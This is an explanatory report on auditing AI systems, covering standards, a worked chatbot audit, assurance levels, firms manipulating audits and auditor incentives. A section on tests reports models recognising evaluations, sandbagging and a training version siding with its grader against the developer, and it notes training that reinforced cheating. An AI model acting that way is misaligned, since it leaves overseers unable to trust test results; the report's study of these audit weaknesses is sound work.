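An audit can use a sound measure and still mislead if it covers only part of what the reader cares about. ORCAA's audit of HireVue examined only the company's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. A job applicant who read HireVue's announcement of the result could easily have thought it applied to all the company's assessments, including those that analysed faces, which had attracted much of the criticism.

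The hiring example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the men and half the women applied for sales jobs and the rest for engineering jobs, and the tool selected 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for sales, and 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for engineering. The overall ratio is still 0.67, but it is 1.00 for sales and 0.50 for engineering. An audit of the sales jobs alone would be accurate but would miss the disparity in engineering.

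The obvious protection is to fix the audit's scope before anyone sees the results and to require every public summary to state which versions, uses and groups the auditor examined. The DRCF added that a certificate may need an expiry date, because many systems change after the audit.

### The technical standards available in 2026

The most prominent international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. Organisations are certified against it through a governance audit, so a certificate does not mean that any particular hiring tool meets a fairness threshold.

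In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the time an audit should take, and checks after certification. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria. These rules should make certificates more consistent, but the audits still check an organisation's management rather than test its products.

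European standards carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that complies with the standard then gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the rules the standard covers.

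The first of these standards, EN 18286, concerns the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and had published it by the end of July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

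The Commission had decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose because it has a different concept of risk and a different aim. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) illustrates the EU's concept. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be well prepared for the Act, but the certificate does not create a presumption that the firm complies with Article 17.

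Most of the other European standards are unfinished. The table draws on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

| Standard | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in July 2025 |
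| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; German consultation ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18229, three parts | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |

When EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they cited late standards in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

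CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the work in October 2025. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that receives a positive response in consultation can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. Several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

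The finished set of standards may still leave auditors without thresholds. The draft risk management standard requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify an acceptable level. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the scope of the draft bias standard as including bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification". This restraint is reasonable, since one number could hardly suit both a hiring tool and a system that controls a power grid. But it may mean that an auditor can check only whether a company set a limit by a proper process and kept to it, not whether the limit was a good one.

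### Who should write the criteria

The companies that build AI systems know them best, and some have written safety frameworks that an auditor could use as criteria. These criteria are useful for checking whether a company keeps its commitments, but much less useful for deciding whether its product is acceptable, because the company can choose criteria it already meets.

Regulators know the law and have a public mandate. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, has written an AI auditing framework with tools for its own investigators and guidance for firms. But a regulator may lack the engineering knowledge to specify a test for every kind of system, and firms that answer to several regulators could face conflicting rules.

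Standards bodies bring together experts from many organisations and countries, and a shared standard spares firms from repeating work in each market. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to use international technical standards in their regulations unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The DRCF thought it needed more study to decide which standards regulators should write and which they could leave to industry.

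Critics object that standards bodies make choices about rights and acceptable harm, although the public has no vote in them and can see little of their work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working papers to the public.

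The European Commission replied that the work needs people with technical and industrial expertise, and that companies are the standards' main users. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the AI committee's members. The survey doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the Commission has no official statistics on the members' interests and cannot see their employers on the committee's platform. An expert who counts as independent may also have clients in the industry.

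Its evidence that particular groups take part is stronger. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process.

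The Commission also stressed its own supervision. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to give legal effect to a standard, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Anyone can comment on a draft during public consultation, but comments have less influence when the fast procedure defers them to the next version.

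On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

The Ombudsman's decision concerned the Commission's conduct and leaves open which choices a technical committee should make. The COMPAS dispute suggests a division of labour. Technical experts can show that two definitions of fairness conflict and specify how to measure each one, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worse to jail someone who would not have reoffended or to release someone who will reoffend. Lawmakers or regulators should make that choice in public and leave the method of measurement to the standards bodies. The AI Act lets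 the Commission take on more of this work by issuing its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, but it had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman's inquiry.

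## How an audit is carried out and how much confidence it gives

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about savings. Only the bank's qualified advisers may recommend an investment, and the bank claims that the chatbot recommends one in fewer than 1% of these conversations. It hires an independent auditor to check the claim.

No standard exists for this exact kind of audit, but accountants have a general one. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers the examination of almost anything other than past financial accounts. Its steps work reasonably well for auditing a chatbot.

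### One audit from start to finish

The auditor and the bank first agree on the scope. They specify the version of the chatbot, the period and the channels, such as the website and the mobile app, and define what counts as a recommendation. They also agree on what the auditor may publish. A narrow scope can mislead readers, as in the HireVue audit, or exclude an important question. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the agreement for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. OpenAI found in its own analysis that a training run behind the model had reinforced complex cheating.

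Next, the auditor asks for the chatbot's instructions and filters, a log of changes, customer complaints and the bank's own test results. The auditor may easily spot inconsistencies between these documents, but missing ones are harder to notice. The IAASB requires auditors to ask managers about any known or suspected breaches, and to request a written statement that the bank has handed over everything relevant. A dishonest manager can sign such a statement, so the auditor has to compare it with the other evidence. If the statement proves unreliable, the auditor must also reconsider how far to trust everything else those managers provided.

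Interviews help the auditor find out whether staff follow the written policy. For example, the policy might require a compliance officer to approve every change to a chatbot's instructions, while the engineers admit that they usually send changes for approval after making them. But staff may not know the answer, or may not want to contradict their manager, so the auditor should speak to several teams and ask to see the approval records for some recent changes.

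The auditor then chooses the tests. Asking the chatbot "Which fund should I buy?" is probably too easy a test, because the bank will have prepared for it. A real customer is more likely to describe a pension and a mortgage over several messages and then ask what people in that position usually do. An auditor who asks only the direct question will learn little about how the chatbot handles this indirect kind. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, not just confirm the results of tests the company selected. They also recommend writing down the questions, measures and pass mark in advance.

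The auditor might draw a random sample of 300 opening questions from the bank's logs and have testers continue each conversation as a customer would. If the bank draws the sample, it can leave out awkward cases. Even a sample drawn honestly will be skewed if the logs omit conversations from the mobile app.

The auditor has to check that the test version has the same instructions, filters and tools as the one customers use. Someone also has to judge the replies, and it is often unclear whether a reply gives information or makes a recommendation. Two people can grade the same replies separately, and the auditor can report how often they disagreed.

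Suppose the graders find two recommendations in the 300 conversations. The observed rate of 0.67% is below the bank's limit, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1%. The bank may call both replies one-off mistakes and correct the chatbot's answers to those two questions, which would leave the cause in place. The IAASB tells auditors to keep a list of all uncorrected errors that are not clearly trivial, and to judge whether they matter individually or together. That judgment has to consider how serious each error is as well as how many there are, because one reply that steers a pensioner's life savings into a risky fund may be worse than ten harmless ones.

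The auditor now forms an opinion. It is clean if the auditor accepts the bank's claim, qualified if the auditor accepts it except for a stated problem, and adverse if the auditor rejects it. An auditor who could not get enough evidence must qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw. The auditor should not count missing evidence in the bank's favor. If the bank refuses to share the logs from its app, for example, the auditor has no grounds for approving the app.

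Finally, the auditor writes a dated report that identifies the criteria, summarises the work and states any limitations. The bank should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document its comments so that it cannot quietly soften the findings. They also suggest the auditor attest that any public summary is fair, because the bank could otherwise publish only the word "passed".

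### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of approving a materially false claim to an acceptably low level. The opinion takes a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the chatbot stayed within the limit." In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion takes a negative form, such as "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the chatbot exceeded the limit."

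For limited assurance on the bank's claim, the auditor might interview staff, read the bank's test results and look for odd patterns in the complaints. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to confirm that the bank's safeguards exist, without relying only on what staff say, and would probably run new tests. If an auditor giving limited assurance finds signs of a serious error, the IAASB requires the auditor to investigate further until they can dismiss or confirm the problem.

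Readers can easily take too much comfort from the negative form, "nothing came to our attention", because its value depends on how hard the auditor looked. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance. It therefore requires the report to summarise the work and to warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

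ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains in *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* that even reasonable assurance always leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion. Auditors test only samples, rely on judgement and usually have evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. The IAASB adds that auditors cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance. An auditor can calculate 95% confidence in the result of a particular test, but that figure accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the bank withheld a document or that the graders misread the replies.

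### What a clean result proves

Now suppose the chatbot makes no recommendations in any of the tests. If it makes one in a share p of real conversations, its chance of passing a single random test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is 0.99% for 300 clean tests. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so the result supports the bank's claim. The probability that the true rate is below 1% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the tests, so it is not necessarily 95%.

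| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A few hundred tests without a failure are enough to support a claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, but they are almost useless for detecting much rarer failures. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a 99.7% chance of passing all 300 tests in an audit. If it holds a million conversations a day, it will still fail about ten times a day. To rule out that failure rate with about 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

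The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the 300 tests count as only 30 and the bound rises to 9.5%. Grading errors weaken the result further. If the graders overlook half of all recommendations, the bound after 300 clean tests doubles to about 2%.

Auditors who worry about rare but catastrophic failures search for them deliberately. An expert who tries to trick a model may quickly find a failure that random tests would almost never reach. But if the expert finds nothing, no simple formula gives an upper bound on how often the model fails, because nobody knows how good the search was.

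The formula also depends on the assumptions that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when someone is testing it. If either is false, running more tests of the same kind will not help.

### When tests do not resemble real use

Suppose 2% of the bank's customers write to the chatbot in Polish, and it recommends investments in half of those conversations but in none of the English ones. Its true failure rate is 1%, but an auditor who tests it only in English will find no failures, whether they run 300 tests or 300,000. Drawing the tests from real conversations helps, as does reporting the results separately for each language and type of customer.

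Ordinary conversations are a poor guide to what happens when someone wants the system to fail. A fraudster will keep trying until something works, so the average failure rate matters less than whether a weakness exists at all. Brundage and colleagues point out that the setting matters too, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a simple chat may still enable harm as part of a larger system that uses several tools over a long task.

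A firm can also exploit the way an auditor scores the tests. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers audits of recommendation systems where two versions of an item do the same harm but receive different scores. A platform can then improve its result without reducing harm by recommending more of the version that scores as less harmful. The paper proposes that auditors group equivalent versions in advance and give every item the worst score in its group. This works only if the auditor knows which versions are equivalent, and the paper's experiments used synthetic data.

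### When a firm changes its answers for the auditor

Firms sometimes know what an outsider is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a tool that regulators and researchers use to search for advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

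A system can also change during a study even when there is no proof that the firm meant to mislead. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collaboration between Meta and independent scientists on political polarisation. Critics later found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

Hiding unfairness from an auditor can take surprisingly little effort. Godinot and colleagues analyse an audit that passes a model if the fairness gap between two groups' selection rates is within a set tolerance. A firm that can recognise the auditor's questions has to change at least this many answers to pass:

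m = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

In an audit of 400 people, split equally between the two groups, a firm can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The earlier hiring tool selected 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. Its vendor could raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.80 by falsely reporting that the tool had selected eight more women.

One defence is to include some questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps because a colleague posing as an ordinary customer has asked them before. If the firm changes any of those answers, the auditor will notice. With k planted questions among n questions in total, the chance of catching a firm that changes m answers is

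1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the firm can't tell a planted question from the others. If q is 1 and the firm changes eight of 400 answers, an audit has a 33% chance of catching the firm with 20 planted questions and an 87% chance with 100.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence. The firm has to answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor uses only some of the answers. A cryptographic technique lets the auditor retrieve those answers without the firm learning which ones were chosen. To be confident of passing, a dishonest firm has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. The method requires the firm's participation, so it suits a regulator with legal powers better than an academic working without the firm's agreement.

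Auditors can also compare a firm's answers with a reference set of cases whose correct outcomes they know. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this offers no protection if the firm knows the reference set, because it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Auditors therefore need private data, and even then a firm may be able to hide some unfairness. Another option is to compare the answers the auditor receives with those from an independent source, but *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) explains that real discrepancies are difficult to tell from statistical noise.

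A firm could instead answer every question honestly and replace the model after the audit. Under the demanding standard set by *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), an audit is "manipulation-proof" if every model the firm could switch to without changing its audited answers has a fairness score close to the auditor's estimate. The firm can change any other answer, but it has to preserve the audited ones because, as *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes, the auditor could ask the same questions again.

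Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness this freedom allows. In the worst case, the firm can widen the gap between two groups by at least

(N − B)/s

where B is the number of cases the auditor checks, s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions the firm could reverse to widen the gap. Suppose a tool assesses 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and selects 3,000 of the men and 2,500 of the women. N is then 9,500: the 7,000 rejected men plus the 2,500 selected women. After an audit of 400 cases, the firm could still widen the gap by 91 percentage points, by selecting almost all the men and almost none of the women.

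Few firms would risk anything so blatant, and the models in the experiments allowed less manipulation than the theoretical worst case. Larger audits reduced the problem but did not remove it. Rechecking the live system at unpredictable times therefore seems more useful than relying on one large audit before launch.

Auditors may soon be able to routinely hide their test questions from developers. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read. MINT Research reports that Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. The computing overhead was less than 5%, but the legal agreements and code reviews took considerable effort.

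In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect all the code and had to trust Google's own services to verify the enclave. An enclave also cannot show by itself that the model inside is the one customers use.

Most of these defences are useless if the auditor is dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier work treats the firm as the adversary and trusts the auditor. It examines what happens when a firm works through a colluding auditor.

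### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone at the firm intending it. Test questions can look artificial, and a capable model may notice. Evaluators in 2026 found that some leading models often considered whether they were being tested, and in some evaluations did so almost every time. A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but it might behave better than it would with a real customer, or deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability, which is known as sandbagging.

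If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate in tests will be only a tenth of its failure rate in real use. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the real rate is then about 10%, not 1%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor learns nothing about the real rate from clean results. The auditor cannot simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

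Auditors can make their tests more realistic, or check records of how the model behaved with real users. With deeper access, they can also look for signs of deception inside the model. However, the lie detectors described earlier did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that auditors should also examine the training process, because a tendency to deceive may appear partway through and then become hidden before the developer finishes the model. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outside assessors to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs.

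Apollo has some evidence that intermediate versions of a model can behave differently. It tested versions of an OpenAI model from a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that such behaviour can become more common during training, but not that it later becomes hidden.

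### How long a report stays valid

Under the IAASB's rules, a financial auditor has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, but must respond if facts emerge that would have changed it. This works for last year's accounts because they stay the same. But AI systems keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

Retraining is the obvious reason to repeat an audit. The auditor can repeat the tests on the new version, but may need new questions if the developer has seen the old ones.

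Smaller changes can matter just as much. If the bank keeps the same model but connects the chatbot to a tool that compares investment funds, the chatbot could become far more likely to recommend a fund. Changes to the chatbot's instructions or filters can have similar effects.

A new use can make a report obsolete even if the system doesn't change. If the bank starts using its savings chatbot to answer questions about pensions, the auditor's sample no longer represents what customers ask. The old report is still accurate about savings, but customers with pensions should not rely on it.

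Brundage and colleagues suggest timing checks to match how quickly the thing being checked can change. Auditors could review a company's management once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change overnight. Each certificate would list the conditions on which it depends and lapse when they no longer hold.

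It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are large enough to cancel its certificate, and experts have not agreed on a threshold. If every edit to a chatbot's instructions counted, the certificate would rarely be in force, but a firm that decided for itself which changes were important would have a reason to report very few.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The level describes the auditor's confidence rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

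| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Authors' estimate of readiness, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, chains of thought and a few internal documents | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff from across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
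| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | The most sophisticated deception, and weaknesses unknown to the whole industry | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, if the methods work | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This level resembles what accountants call limited assurance, and the paper notes that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

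An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use. This should reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but not a determined fraud. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine everything the company does and monitors it continuously, which should reveal most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who suspect that the company would deceive them if it could, such as rival governments that have signed a treaty.

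Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not recommend the highest level for everyone, because deeper audits cost more and expose more sensitive information. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 looks similar to AAL-1. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is closer to AAL-2 in length, but its scope is much narrower than AAL-2 requires.

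The main obstacle to AAL-4 is proving that nothing is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or a company could train a model without telling the auditor. To detect secret training, auditors would need a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power. They would also need "proof of training", a way to verify that a particular computation produced a particular model. Researchers have early versions of some of these tools, but none that work at the scale of a leading developer.

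Zero-knowledge proofs, another promising tool, are a cryptographic method that would let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else. They still need too much computing power for large models. AVERI's enclave pilot used a single graphics chip, and its developers next aim to make the enclave method work across many. AAL-4 would also depend on less technical methods, including rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams working independently of one another.

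The levels are a sensible way to stop a three-week test from passing as a full investigation, but they rank audits by the work that goes into them, not by how often auditors are right. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, describe the levels as preliminary. One way to test the levels is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether the two reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest this method for checking audit quality.

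## Who pays the auditor and how payment affects findings

An auditor with good access and sound methods may still be reluctant to report bad news about a client that pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. In most audit markets, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

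### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor finds that a client's system fails its criteria, and considers reporting that it passes. The truth may cost the auditor future fees, while a false report may bring a penalty if someone detects it. An auditor who cares only about money will report truthfully if

q × P > F

Here q is the chance that someone detects a false report, P is the resulting penalty (including fines, damages and lost business), and F is the future fees the auditor expects to lose by telling the truth.

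If the client pays £50,000 a year and would otherwise stay for four more years, losing it costs the auditor £200,000 in fees. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed £200,000 / 0.05, or £4 million, to outweigh those fees. A small audit firm may not have £4 million, and raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the firm adds no deterrence.

| Situation | F | q | P must exceed |
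|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £200,000 | 5% | £4 million |
| Back-checks raise the chance of detection | £200,000 | 20% | £1 million |
| Rotation leaves the auditor only one more year with the client | £50,000 | 5% | £1 million |
| Back-checks and rotation together | £50,000 | 20% | £250,000 |
| The client also buys £200,000 of consulting | £400,000 | 5% | £8 million |

Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an audit, work best against habitual offenders. If a regulator rechecks one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies a single report has an 80% chance of escaping a recheck, but one who falsifies 15 has less than a 4% chance of escaping on all of them.

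Reputation can encourage or discourage honesty. An auditor known for accuracy has more to lose from exposure, which raises P. But if clients want leniency, giving one of them a strict report can drive away others, which raises F. Reputation therefore encourages honesty mainly when the people who rely on audit reports have some influence over who gets hired.

The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest, and unconscious bias, which may mislead honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A larger penalty will do little to correct a bias the auditor doesn't notice.

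### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to measure the plant's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them, so a firm that filed inaccurate ones had almost no chance of being penalized.

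Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample consisted of the 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private auditors. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for a package of four changes:

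- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

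Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

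The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from water pollution at the worst plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to take strong action against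 large violations. It warned plants of closure or ordered their power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the treated plants at once. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Two years may also be too short to show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

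### What carries over to AI

The experiment is most relevant to AI audits that produce a number. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records, or test a bank's chatbot with a new sample of questions. The firm has to preserve the version the first auditor tested, because repeating the test on an updated system cannot show whether the first report was accurate.

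Sampling error will give two honest auditors somewhat different results. A regulator should therefore look for differences too large to be chance, or for an auditor whose results tend to favour the client across many audits.

Back-checks are harder when an audit depends on judgement. Two experts who try to make a model assist with a cyberattack may find different weaknesses, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing each other's findings. A back-checker can still check whether the first auditor ran the tests described in its report and disclosed the failures in its notes. This would catch auditors who sell reports without doing the work.

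Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can replace one another. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms did similar work with standard equipment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and many of these organisations focus on a single type of risk.

### Rating agencies and Enron

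Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued debt paid credit-rating agencies to assess how safe it was, and could switch to an agency that gave better ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that assigned the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

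In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This stopped issuers from withholding the fee after seeing a bad rating, but they could still choose a different agency next time.

Arthur Andersen's failure at the energy company Enron shows how consulting worsens an auditor's conflict of interest. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest report put all $52 million at risk, not just the auditing fee. Andersen also had to audit arrangements that its own consultants had helped design, which meant criticising colleagues as well as a client.

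With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have had to exceed $1 billion to outweigh even one year of these fees. Andersen lost its entire business after Enron collapsed, probably a larger penalty than that, yet the risk did not deter it. One explanation is that the comparison between gain and expected penalty applies to individual staff as well as to firms. Brundage and colleagues note that Andersen's internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy. The staff on the Enron account could gain from keeping Enron happy, while the whole firm bore the risk.

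### How Northeastern protected the Pymetrics audit

Northeastern University's audit of Pymetrics in 2020 shows how auditors can accept a client's money and still limit the client's influence. The university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* set a fixed fee of $104,465 in three instalments. Pymetrics paid all of it before the researchers delivered their findings, so it could not withhold payment over a bad result. The money went to the university as a grant, not to the researchers personally.

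The university had the final say over the report. Pymetrics had 30 days to review it before publication and could ask the university to remove proprietary information. The company could also start fixing any problems and have the report record those efforts, but it could not otherwise edit or suppress the results. *Algorithm Audits*, by Christo Wilson, who led the audit, makes the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report public, so readers can check these terms. Wilson also signed an agreement not to work for Pymetrics' competitors, which protected the company's secrets. An agreement meant to protect the audit's independence would have to restrict him from working for Pymetrics itself.

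A single project also put little future income at stake, whereas a firm that audits a company every year may want to keep it as a client. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the audit firm BABL AI conducts the annual bias audit that pymetrics undergoes to comply with New York City law. BABL AI therefore has the usual incentive to keep its client satisfied, though this is not evidence that the incentive has affected its findings.

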